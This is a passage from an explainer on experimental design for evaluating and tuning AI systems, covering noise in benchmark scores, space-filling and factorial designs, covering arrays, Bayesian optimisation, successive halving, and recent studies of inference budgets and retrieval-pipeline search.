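For AI systems, the condition about measurement error is the hardest to meet. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points if the runs are independent. A true two-point difference would then have the wrong sign nearly four times in ten. In the invented example, she would reach 60% only about six times in ten if she tried the budget first, and about four times in ten if she tried the scaffold first. Trying the scaffold first would work only when a lucky score made her keep a scaffold that was slightly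 worse at the budget she was using.

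## Designs that mix discrete choices and continuous settings

A two-level design suits tool access, which is either on or off. It suits temperature and token budget less well, because testing only two values doesn't show how the score changes between them. Suppose the model in the running example solves 40% of the tasks at temperature 0 and 42% at temperature 1. The score may rise steadily between the two, climb to 50% halfway and fall back, or reach 42% at temperature 0.2 and stay there.

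### Fitting a curve to one setting

With a third level, the evaluator can fit a quadratic,

score = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the temperature. If c is negative, the curve peaks at x = −b/(2c). With invented scores of 40%, 46% and 42% at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, the fit gives a = 40, b = 22 and c = −20, so the peak is at 0.55.

That precision is misleading, because a quadratic passes exactly through any three points and no data are left to check the fit. Curvature is also hard to measure. The evaluator estimates it from the sum 40 − 2 × 46 + 42 = −10. If the errors are independent, doubling the middle score makes the variance of that sum 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times the variance of one score. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the sum has a standard error of about 12. The evaluator therefore cannot distinguish her peak from a straight line.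 She would need about six times as many trials to put −10 two standard errors from zero. Running the same tasks at every temperature helps, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel.

Testing four or five levels makes it possible to check the shape of the curve. A quadratic fits a plateau poorly because it has to turn down after its peak. A *Gaussian process* is more flexible and assumes only that nearby settings have similar scores. One common version sets the correlation between the scores at settings a and b to exp(−((a − b)/l)²), where l is a length scale estimated from the data. If l is 0.3, the correlation is 0.89 for temperatures 0.1 apart and 0.06 for temperatures 0.5 apart. The fitted model gives a predicted curve with an uncertainty band that narrows near the tested settings and widens between them. A sudden jump between two tested values can still fall outside the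 band.

The evaluator can check the peak of any of these curves by resampling. She draws 100 tasks at random from her 100, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and records where it peaks. She does this a thousand times. If the peaks scatter over the whole range, she has not located the peak.

For token budgets spaced by ratio, x should be the base-10 logarithm of the budget. The slope is then the number of points gained per tenfold increase. A log scale makes sense for a setting that spans several orders of magnitude and whose effect depends mainly on proportional changes. It does not work for temperature, which can be zero.

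### How scores change with the token budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves at the UK AI Security Institute. They crossed six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with five benchmarks and two kinds of feedback, all in one simple scaffold. One kind of feedback indicated whether each answer was correct, and the other only confirmed that the scaffold had saved it. A model could submit answers repeatedly until it had used 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Every model attempted every task five times under each kind of feedback, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts.

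McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, so one long attempt gave a result for every smaller budget. This saves a great deal of money compared with running separate attempts at each budget, but the resulting curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. The method also assumes that a model with a limit of one million tokens would behave just as it does in the first million tokens of a longer attempt, which is doubtful if the model is told its limit and paces itself.

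The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest one in common use. The figures after ± are probably the spread across models. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
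| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

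McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond the usual budgets. The last column supports this for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because its budget rose by little more than a third. On a log scale, its score was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. That slope is uncertain because it comes from a short stretch of the curve, but it is consistent with their finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

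To decide whether a curve had flattened, they compared the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

A curve counted as a plateau if its slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve was "still rising" if the last doubling of the budget added 0.3 points. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes out of 500 attempts during that doubling are enough to meet this threshold. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks, one is enough. The plateau labels for individual models are therefore weak evidence, and the average gains are more reliable.

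The curves also differed between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. On 71 cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the newer ones gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Model and budget interact here, so a comparison at a small budget understates the newer models' lead. On SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the steepness of a model's curve had little to do with its age.

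An evaluator with a fixed token budget must also choose whether to use it on one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget among ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. A user would get the larger gain only if she could recognise the right answer among the ten.

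### Temperature, prompt and reasoning mode in one factorial

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, crossed four temperatures with two prompts and two reasoning modes, which made 16 configurations, or cells. One prompt gave only the problem and the answer format, and the other also told the model to solve the problem step by step. Grok-4.1, an xAI model, responded once to each of 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems in each configuration, for 624 responses in all. These are the numbers of correct answers.

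| Temperature | Reasoning on, plain prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning off, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 6 of 78 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 1.0 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 | 3 of 78 |

Reasoning mode clearly matters, since the model solved 172 of 312 (55%) with it on and 23 of 312 (7%) with it off. One response per cell is enough for this main effect because each side of the comparison pools eight cells.

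Salah and Muneer ran each cell only once, which is not enough to support their claim that the plain prompt peaks at moderate temperatures or their recommendation to use it at 0.4 to 0.7. The prompt solved 23 of the 39 problems at its peak, compared with 21 and 20 at other temperatures. In Liu and Han's coding experiment, rerunning an unchanged configuration flipped 13% of outcomes. At that rate, about five of the 39 problems would change between identical runs, which would typically move the total by about two. Without repeat runs, the true rate for these problems is unknown.

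In the reported results, the plain prompt also leads by three problems at temperature 0.7 but trails by three at 1.0, a swing of six. By the same rough estimate, chance would typically produce a swing of about three, and this swing is the largest in the table, so it is at best suggestive evidence that the better prompt depends on temperature.

The most striking claim is that reasoning multiplies accuracy by 6 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. With reasoning on, the model solved 42 of 78 problems at temperature 0 and 43 at temperature 1. Nearly all of the increase in the multiplier comes from the drop from 7 to 3 correct answers with reasoning off. Two more answers correct by chance at temperature 1 would have cut the multiplier to 8.6. Reasoning raised accuracy by between 45 and 51 percentage points at every temperature, and the experiment gives no good reason to prefer one of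 these temperatures to another. Collecting five responses per cell would have taken 3,120 responses and shown how often the result on each problem changes when the settings stay the same.

### Grids, random draws and evenly spread points

Salah and Muneer tested a full grid. Besides growing quickly with the number of factors, a grid keeps returning to the same few values.

Suppose the evaluator can test 25 combinations of temperature and token budget. A five-by-five grid tests five budgets, each at five temperatures. If temperature turns out not to matter, she has tested the same five budgets five times. With 25 random draws, she would have tested 25 different budgets. A smooth curve fitted through those 25 budgets averages out some of the noise, as the grid's repeats do, and also shows how performance changes between the grid's five values.

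In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) compared random searches for tuning neural networks with grid searches from an earlier study. The grid searches averaged 100 trials, where a trial means training one network. With seven settings to tune, random searches of eight trials did as well as the grids or better. Bergstra and Bengio fitted Gaussian processes to the results and found that only one to four of the seven settings mattered much on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between data sets, so nobody could have designed the right small grid in advance.

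Random search did less well on a harder problem with up to 32 settings. Bergstra and Bengio compared 128 random trials with the results of experts who had combined small grids with hand-tuning and had used 41 trials on average. Random search was better on one data set, about equal on four and worse on three.

How far this argument applies to AI scaffolds depends on how many of their settings matter, which is an open question. It also applies only to settings that can take many values. Tool access, for example, is either on or off, and random sampling usually produces unequal numbers of each, so a balanced factorial design measures the effect of turning it on more precisely.

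*Simple random sampling* needs a probability distribution for each setting. For the token budget, the evaluator can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and use a budget of 10^(4 + 2u), which makes 10,000–100,000 as likely as 100,000–1,000,000. Because the draws are independent, she can stop early, add more later, or drop one when a computer fails. She should not drop a configuration that caused its own crash, since that crash is a result. For a controlled comparison, Bergstra and Bengio recommend drawing one set of random combinations of the other settings and reusing it for every level of the factor of interest. With 20 draws of everything except the scaffold, she could compare scaffolds A and B in 20 matched pairs.

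Random points form clumps and leave gaps. A *Latin hypercube* prevents this within each individual setting. For n configurations, it divides each setting's range into n equal intervals, places one value in each interval, and shuffles each setting's values separately before combining them. The combinations can still be poorly spread. With five configurations, there is a 1 in 60 chance that temperature always rises or always falls as the budget increases, so the evaluator can't separate their effects. The usual remedy is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose closest two points are furthest apart. The evaluator also has to fix n in advance, because stopping halfway leaves half the intervals empty.

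A *low-discrepancy sequence* puts each new point into a gap left by the earlier ones. The simplest example in one dimension begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. The Sobol sequence does something similar in many dimensions. The evaluator specifies the number of settings, receives points with coordinates between 0 and 1, and converts them to actual setting values. For example, 0.25 could become a temperature of 0.25 or a budget of about 32,000 tokens. A missing point leaves a gap. With many settings and few configurations, the sequence does hardly better than random draws.

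Bergstra and Bengio also tested these methods by simulation. They placed a target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions and counted how often each method hit it with up to 512 points. Some grids were the best method for hitting cube-shaped targets, but most were the worst. No grid was competitive when the target was long and thin, as it is when some settings hardly matter. Latin hypercubes did no better than random draws. The Sobol sequence did better by a few percentage points, mostly with samples of 100 to 300. An evaluator who plans to test 50 configurations therefore loses little by drawing them at random.

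### Spreading settings within each discrete level

The simulation had no discrete factors. When a design includes them, its temperatures can be evenly spread overall even though most of the high ones are tested with scaffold B. A difference between scaffolds may then be partly due to temperature.

A *sliced Latin hypercube* is a large Latin hypercube made up of smaller ones, called slices, with one slice for each combination of discrete levels. The running example has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of prompt, scaffold and tool access, so five points per slice makes 120 configurations. Adding reasoning effort as a discrete factor with three levels would raise that to 360.

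A *marginally coupled* design needs fewer runs because it only requires the points at each level of each individual discrete factor to form a Latin hypercube. For example, the points for scaffold A are evenly spread, and so are the points without tools, but the points for scaffold A without tools may not be.

In *Doubly Coupled Designs for Computer Experiments with both Qualitative and Quantitative Factors*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) propose a compromise that also spreads the points evenly for every combination of two discrete factors. The table restates their eight-run example in the terms of the running example. The last column shows temperatures from another of their designs, which is only marginally coupled.

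| Run | Scaffold | Tools | Token budget | Temperature, doubly coupled | Temperature, marginally coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | off | 13,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | B | on | 133,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | A | on | 42,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | B | off | 422,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | A | off | 237,000 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 6 | B | on | 24,000 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 7 | A | on | 750,000 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
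| 8 | B | off | 75,000 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In the last column, scaffold A has two temperatures below 0.5 and two above, and so does B. But scaffold A without tools and scaffold B with tools have only low temperatures, while the other two combinations have only high ones. The difference between low and high temperatures is therefore aliased with the interaction between scaffold and tools, just as two interactions were in the half fraction. In the doubly coupled column, every combination has one low and one high temperature.

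With more discrete factors, a doubly coupled design needs fewer configurations than a sliced design. Three factors with three levels each have 27 combinations, so a sliced design with four points per combination needs 108 configurations. A doubly coupled design with four points for each combination of levels of any two factors needs 36. Yang and colleagues' constructions assume that all the discrete factors have the same number of levels, which rules out the running example, whose factors have four, three and two levels. Yang and colleagues also prove that such a design cannot have more discrete factors than each factor has levels, so it can have at most two on/off factors. *Construction of Marginally Coupled Designs by Subspace Theory* (He, Lin and Sun, 2022) lists some ready-made marginally coupled designs for three-level factors.

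These designs come from work on computer simulations, which often give the same answer every time. When each score instead has a standard error of 5 points, exactly even spacing probably matters less than avoiding large imbalances. A sensible substitute is to shuffle the temperatures and budgets among the discrete combinations a few thousand times and keep the most even result.

### Computer-generated optimal designs

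An *optimal design* starts from the analysis the evaluator plans to do. She supplies a list of allowed configurations, a formula for the score and the number of configurations she can test. A program then swaps configurations in and out of the design until it can no longer improve a measure of precision. The most common choice, D-optimality, is to minimise the volume of the joint confidence region for the formula's coefficients.

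In the running example, without the memory threshold, a formula might have one constant, three coefficients for the four prompts, two for the scaffolds, one for tools, and a straight-line term and a curved term for each of temperature and log budget. That makes 11 coefficients. Letting the budget's slope differ between scaffolds adds two more, so she needs at least 13 configurations. She should test more than that, because fitting 13 coefficients to 13 scores leaves no extra scores for checking the fit.

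A program that chooses test points from an assumed formula can handle unequal numbers of levels and awkward constraints well, but a poor formula can produce a poor design. If an evaluator assumes that temperature has a straight-line effect and asks for four temperatures between 0 and 1, the program will put two at 0 and two at 1. The estimated slope then has little more than half the variance it would have with four evenly spaced temperatures, but the evaluator can't detect a peak in the middle. Adding a curved term to the formula makes the program include points in the middle of the range. An evaluator who knows little about the shape of the curve is better off with evenly spread points.

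### Conditional parameters and forbidden combinations

To randomly sample a conditional parameter such as the memory threshold, the evaluator first draws the scaffold, then draws a threshold if the scaffold is C. Bergstra and Bengio did the same when they drew the number of layers in a network and then eight settings for each layer. With a Latin hypercube, the evaluator can spread temperature and budget over all configurations and spread the thresholds separately over those with scaffold C. In a formula, she can enter the threshold as its difference from a reference value, say 70%, and enter zero for A and B. The effect of scaffold C is then its effect at a threshold of 70%.

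Some combinations of settings duplicate one another. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of greedy decoding, where temperature may have no effect because the model always picks the most likely next token. If so, testing five temperatures with greedy decoding repeats the same configuration five times.

Other combinations cannot run. Suppose prompt 4 tells the model to use its tools, so the evaluator forbids it when tools are off. If she draws prompt and tool access together and redraws whenever she gets the forbidden pair, seven of the eight pairs remain and prompt 4 gets one seventh of the configurations. If she draws the prompt first and then picks from the tool settings it allows, prompt 4 gets a quarter. Both methods are acceptable, but their averages over the declared space weight the configurations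 differently. Deleting forbidden points from a Latin hypercube or a fractional factorial design damages its balance. For an optimal design, she leaves them off the list of candidates.

### Two measures of coverage

When every setting has a known range and every discrete factor a complete list of levels, the evaluator can calculate how well her configurations cover the space. (Open-ended text has no such list.)

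One measure of a design is the largest distance from any possible configuration to the nearest tested one. To calculate it, the evaluator first rescales each continuous setting to run from 0 to 1, using the logarithm for budgets. If she divides the square of temperature and log budget into 25 equal squares and tests the centre of each, no point is more than 0.14 from a tested configuration. That is a difference of 0.14 in temperature alone, or a factor of 1.9 in budget alone.

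Discrete factors make the result on this measure much worse. Scaffolds A and B have no natural distance between them, so it is safest to measure distance separately within each of the 24 discrete combinations. With one configuration at the centre of each, the largest distance is 0.71. Repeating the 25 cells in every combination would take 600 configurations, even without the memory threshold. A short distance in settings also does not guarantee similar scores, since the score can jump between neighbouring budgets.

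The other measure counts combinations of levels. A *covering array* of strength t contains every combination of levels of any t factors at least once, whereas an orthogonal array contains each combination equally often. According to 2019 tutorial slides from NIST, the American standards institute, covering arrays always exist and are never larger than orthogonal ones. Ackerman and colleagues used a covering array to plan tests of a system that summarises code. They counted roughly 200,000 combinations of 15 factors, but 13 tests were enough to include every pair of levels.

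Continuous settings must first be divided into bins. Five bins each for temperature and budget make 25 pairs, and each configuration covers exactly one of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 configurations. Twenty-five configurations are also enough to cover all the pairs across the five settings that all three scaffolds share.

The memory threshold raises this number. Its five bins form 25 pairs with the five temperature bins, and covering every pair takes 25 configurations with scaffold C. Scaffolds A and B each need another five to cover every temperature bin, so the minimum is 35 configurations.

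Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) describe in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* how to calculate this coverage for any set of tests. The five shared settings have 141 pairs of levels, and the sweep of 15 configurations described earlier covers 66 of them, or 47%. Simos, Kleine and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, also define a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which the tests include every valid combination of levels. The sweep scores zero on this measure because it never changes two factors together. Readers can't interpret a claim such as "47% pairwise coverage" unless the evaluator says which measure she used and how she chose the bins.

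Covering arrays are good at finding faults, such as a tool that crashes under one particular scaffold, but they measure effects poorly because a pair of levels may appear only once, with everything else different from the other runs. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this and pool 20 covering arrays, totaling 265 configurations, then fit a regression to 30 simulated scores per configuration.

Their illustration also shows, unintentionally, how a regression can produce false effects. They gave every configuration a random true accuracy unrelated to its settings, yet model type and temperature appeared to have strong effects in the regression, with p-values below 0.001. The likely reason is that the regression treated the 30 scores from each configuration as independent evidence about its settings. Those scores all share the same randomly assigned accuracy, so the calculated standard errors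 were less than half the correct size.

### What 59 random draws guarantee

Random sampling offers a different kind of assurance. If a share p of the declared space is good by some definition, the chance that n independent draws include at least one good configuration is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If configurations are drawn independently at random, 59 draws have a 95.2% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. For the top 1%, a 95% chance takes 299 draws. These draw counts don't depend on how many factors there are or how they interact.

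The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "top 5%" depends on the evaluator's sampling rule. Giving scaffold C 71% of the draws instead of a third changes which configurations are in the top 5%. The formula also doesn't show how far the best configuration is above the rest of that group. If the cutoff for the top 5% is a score of 60%, the best configuration might score 61% or 90%.

The second case is plausible when a high score needs several things at once. Suppose the best results require one particular prompt, scaffold C, tools on, a threshold within the right fifth of its range and a budget in the top quarter of the log scale. With each choice drawn evenly, the chance of drawing all five is

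1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/480.

Fifty-nine draws would include such a configuration only about 12% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take more than 1,400 draws. If the draws include it, the evaluator still has to recognise it from noisy scores.

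## Searches that use earlier results to choose the next configuration

Except in the adaptive sweep, the configurations in the designs described so far are fixed before testing begins. This wastes trials when an evaluator wants the best reachable score, because she might, for example, have to keep testing scaffold A after it has produced twenty poor results. An adaptive search uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration.

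### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is the standard adaptive method when each score takes a lot of time, compute or money to obtain. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. A *surrogate model* is a statistical model, fitted to the scores so far, that predicts the scores of untested configurations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An *acquisition function* turns each prediction into a single number for how useful it would be to test that configuration.

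In the running example, the search goes like this:

1. The evaluator tests an initial set of perhaps 30 configurations, drawn at random or spread evenly over the space.
2. She fits a surrogate, often a Gaussian process, to the 30 scores. It gives every untested configuration a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ.
3. She calculates the acquisition function for the untested configurations and picks the one with the highest value.
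4. She tests that configuration.
5. She adds its score to the data, refits the surrogate and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Testing one configuration at a time is slow if each test takes hours. To choose several to run in parallel, an experimenter can treat the surrogate model's predicted score for the first pick as a real result, refit the model, and pick the next.

The best-known acquisition function is *expected improvement*. Let b be the best score so far. A configuration that scores s improves on it by s − b if s is higher, and by zero otherwise. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, the average improvement is

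EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose the best score is 0.50 and the choice is between two configurations. The surrogate predicts 0.48 for the first, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.52 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their expected improvements are

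first: −0.02 × 0.421 + 0.10 × 0.391 = 0.031

second: 0.02 × 0.841 + 0.02 × 0.242 = 0.022.

The search tries the first configuration, even though its predicted score is below the current best of 0.50, because it has about a 12% chance of exceeding 0.60. The second configuration has almost no chance of exceeding 0.60. It is twice as likely to beat 0.50 (84% against 42%), but it would do so by very little.

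### When the best score is itself uncertain

The formula treats b as exact, but for AI systems it is usually a noisy estimate. A score of 0.50 from one attempt at each of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 0.05, and the highest of many such scores is probably above that configuration's true score.

Suppose true scores in this space average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and one configuration measured 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05. The best estimate of its true score is a weighted average of 0.40 and 0.50, about 0.47. With b = 0.47, the expected improvements are 0.045 for the first configuration and 0.050 for the second, so the search now tries the second. An overestimated b makes modest, reliable gains look worthless and pushes the search towards configurations with a small chance of a large gain.

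The simplest remedy is to give the surrogate the standard error of each score and set b to the surrogate's highest prediction among the tested configurations. A more thorough method averages the expected improvement over the plausible true scores of the configurations tested so far. In both methods, σ should measure uncertainty about the configuration's true score, excluding the random variation in a single run.

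Noisy scores also make repeats useful, whereas retesting a configuration with exact scores could never improve on b. Another 100 trials on the apparent winner may be more useful than testing a new configuration, so the search needs a rule that allows repeats.

### Surrogates for mixed spaces

A Gaussian process predicts scores from the distances between configurations, but there is no natural distance between scaffolds. A common workaround is *one-hot coding*, which gives each level its own coordinate. Scaffold A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0) and C becomes (0, 0, 1). The five settings that all three scaffolds share then need ten coordinates: four for the prompt, three for the scaffold, and one each for tools, temperature and token budget.

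In step 3, software often treats all the coordinates as continuous when it searches for the highest acquisition value, so it may propose a point such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), which doesn't correspond to any scaffold. Rounding to the largest coordinate gives scaffold A. If the evaluator records the score at (1, 0, 0), the surrogate's uncertainty at the proposed point may stay high, and the software may propose that point again, so she tests the same configuration twice. If she records the score at the proposed point, the surrogate can predict different scores for points that all round to scaffold A.

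One fix is to round inside the surrogate, so that every point that rounds to A gets the same prediction. The running example has only 24 combinations of prompt, scaffold and tools, so a simpler fix is to look for the best temperature and budget within each combination and compare the 24 results.

**Kernels for categories.** A *kernel* is the formula for the correlation between the scores of two configurations. For discrete settings, a simple kernel is the share of settings that match. Two configurations with the same prompt and tools but different scaffolds match on two of three settings, which gives 0.67. If their temperatures are 0.1 apart and their budgets are equal, the temperature kernel from the previous section gives 0.89. Multiplying the two values gives 0.60, and averaging them gives 0.78. Averaging assumes that the temperature curve has the same shape in every scaffold. Multiplying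 lets the shape differ, so it suits settings that interact strongly, but it needs more data because each result is less informative about other configurations.

SMAC, a widely used optimiser, can use a random forest instead of a Gaussian process. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. Each tree splits the configurations into groups using questions such as "is the scaffold C?" or "is the budget above 100,000?", then predicts a configuration's score from the average of its group. SMAC uses the disagreement between trees as its estimate of uncertainty. Categories don't need to be coded as numbers, but the trees can agree about regions where nothing has been tested, which makes the uncertainty estimate too low there, so SMAC also tries some random configurations.

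The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) models how common each setting is among good configurations and among the rest, instead of predicting scores. Suppose the evaluator has tested 40 configurations and counts the best 10 as good. If scaffold C appears in 6 of those 10 and in 9 of the other 30, the ratio of its frequencies is 0.6/0.3 = 2. TPE favours configurations with high ratios. The original version multiplies the ratios of separate settings, so it can miss a prompt that works only with one scaffold. A multivariate version models the settings together.

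CoCaBO chooses each discrete setting with a *bandit*, a rule that picks the levels with good past results more often while still trying the rest. It then chooses the continuous settings with a Gaussian process. Because each discrete setting has its own bandit, the search can take a long time to find a good pairing of prompt and scaffold.

Casmopolitan searches near the best configuration so far, within a *trust region* that grows after successes and shrinks after failures. For discrete settings, the region's size is the number of settings that may change. In the running example, allowing one change gives 7 of the 24 discrete combinations (counting the current one), and allowing two gives 18. Like the adaptive sweep, a search limited to one change can miss two changes that help only together. Casmopolitan partly compensates by restarting elsewhere once the region becomes very small.

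**Conditional parameters.** Scaffolds A and B have no memory threshold, and entering zero for it would make a Gaussian process treat them as similar to scaffold C with a very low threshold. A better kernel compares thresholds only when both configurations use C. TPE can estimate its densities for the threshold using only configurations that use C. Fitting a separate surrogate for each scaffold also works, but then results about temperature in A don't improve predictions for B. *IRAH* (2026) handles structure differently for retrieval pipelines, which look up passages in a collection of documents and add them to a model's prompt. It uses a search tree to explore the structural choices and coarse numerical values, and a separate local search to refine the numbers.

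### Dropping weak configurations early

Bayesian optimisation saves trials by choosing configurations well. *Successive halving* saves them by giving up on bad ones quickly. The evaluator tests many configurations on a few tasks, keeps the better half, doubles the tasks and repeats. With 160 tasks available, a schedule could look like this:

| Round | Configurations | Tasks for each | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
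| 1 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | | | 1,600 |

Testing all 32 configurations on 160 tasks would take 5,120 trials. If each round keeps the earlier results and runs only the missing tasks, the total falls to 960, but the scores of the remaining configurations then still include any luck that helped them advance.

Early elimination can drop the best configuration by chance. Suppose one configuration truly solves 60% of tasks and the other 31 each solve 50%. If outcomes are independent and the evaluator breaks ties at random, the first round drops the best configuration about one time in four. Starting with 20 tasks each reduces that to a little under one in five. Using the same tasks for every configuration also lowers the risk.

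Other losses are systematic, so measuring more carefully won't prevent them. If the ten cheapest or easiest tasks come first, the first round favors configurations that do well on easy tasks, so the order should be random. The risk is greater when each round increases the token budget instead of the number of tasks. In the invented example from the section on sweeps, the new scaffold was slightly worse than the old one with a small budget but far better with a large one. A first round with small budgets would tend to eliminate the new scaffold, and with enough tasks it would do so almost every time.

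*Hyperband* hedges against this by running several schedules. The first could be the schedule in the table. The second could run 10 configurations on 80 tasks, then run the best 5 on all 160, and the third could run 10 configurations on all 160 tasks. Each schedule takes 1,600 trials. The third is a useful check on the others because it never eliminates a configuration early, but running all three triples the number of trials.

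*RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran two searches on retrieval pipelines with five random seeds each, using between 20 and 5,000 questions. With 20 questions, results varied greatly between seeds, especially for TPE. They became steadier at 100 to 200 questions and improved little after that. This suggests that a first round of ten tasks is risky unless the differences between configurations are very large.

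Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, cut two sets of 1,000 questions to 100. To save money, they also cut the medical document collection to a quarter of its size and the Wikipedia collection from about 178,000 passages to 1,000. The cuts made almost no difference on medical questions, but on questions about Wikipedia pages, TPE and random search ended with worse configurations. Finding the right passage is much easier among 1,000 than among 178,000, which may explain the worse choices. A cheap first round therefore has to use a smaller sample without changing the problem.

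### Experiments on language-model pipelines

A retrieval pipeline has settings much like those in the running example: the model that writes the answer, the *embedding model* that matches questions to passages, the length of the passages, and the number retrieved.

*Faster, Cheaper, Better* (Barker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) searched over five numerical settings, four answering models and two embedding models for configurations with low cost, low delay, few unsupported claims and helpful answers. No single configuration was best on all four measures. On the financial questions, for example, the configuration with the fewest unsupported claims scored 98.1 out of 100 for support and cost $585 per million queries, while the cheapest scored 81.6 and cost $91.

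Each search was judged by its *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs its best configurations cover. Each search tested 50 configurations and ran with five seeds. Bayesian optimisation drew its first 20 configurations from an evenly spread Sobol sequence, then clearly outperformed searches that used uniform random draws or Sobol points throughout. It did better when it allowed for noise.

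This is decent evidence that a surrogate helps when the goal is a range of trade-offs, but weaker evidence that it helps find the highest accuracy. Cost and delay depend on the settings in fairly regular ways, so a surrogate can probably learn them from a few tests, which may explain part of its lead. The question sets that guided the search were also small, with 30 financial and 43 medical questions. The scores for support and helpfulness came from a product of Trustwise, where four of the six authors worked.

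*MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) searched for the best model to play each role in a team of agents, testing the teams on GAIA. It described each model by numbers for its abilities and prices instead of a one-hot code, so that a result with one model also informed predictions about similar ones. The search used Gaussian processes to propose an ideal set of numbers for each role, then converted each set into a real model. This conversion is still rounding and has the usual difficulties, but nearby points now represent similar models.

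Configurations chosen later in the search cost over 45% less on average than the random ones that started it, with similar average accuracy. Cost was one of the search's two goals, so the search worked as intended. But comparing two phases of one search can't show whether an equal number of further random draws would have found an equally good team. Teams that mixed models also cost up to 65.8% less than teams built from a single model, without losing accuracy. That supports mixing models, regardless of which search method finds the mixture.

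*Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the surrogate with a language model. After each test, one agent examines the failed questions and works out whether the pipeline failed to retrieve the right passage or the model had the passage and still answered wrongly. A second agent uses that diagnosis, along with public rankings and prices of the candidate models, to propose the next configuration.

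The search space included 35 answering models, 13 embedding models, five reranking options (a reranker reorders the passages found), and several other discrete and continuous settings. Each search tested 30 configurations on 100 questions and ran with ten seeds. Strand and colleagues then scored the chosen configurations on 300 held-out questions. The table gives the average share of answers that a judging model accepted.

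| Search | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.4% | 27.0% | 70.6% |
| TPE | 78.4% | 30.1% | 72.4% |
| Language model, scores only | 81.9% | 29.8% | 78.0% |
| Language model, diagnosis and rankings | 82.5% | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| Top-ranked options, no search | 70.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% |

The full agent beat random search by 5 to 8 points, and after 10 configurations it had matched or beaten TPE's result after 30. On two of the three datasets, most of the gain came from letting a language model propose configurations, since the version without diagnosis or rankings came within about a point of the full agent. A language model can draw on information from its training about which of the 35 answering models are much stronger than others, whereas random search and TPE have to test the models to find out. The comparison doesn't include a random search limited to the strongest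 five or six models, which would show how much of the lead comes from this information. Ranking alone is not enough, as the last row shows.

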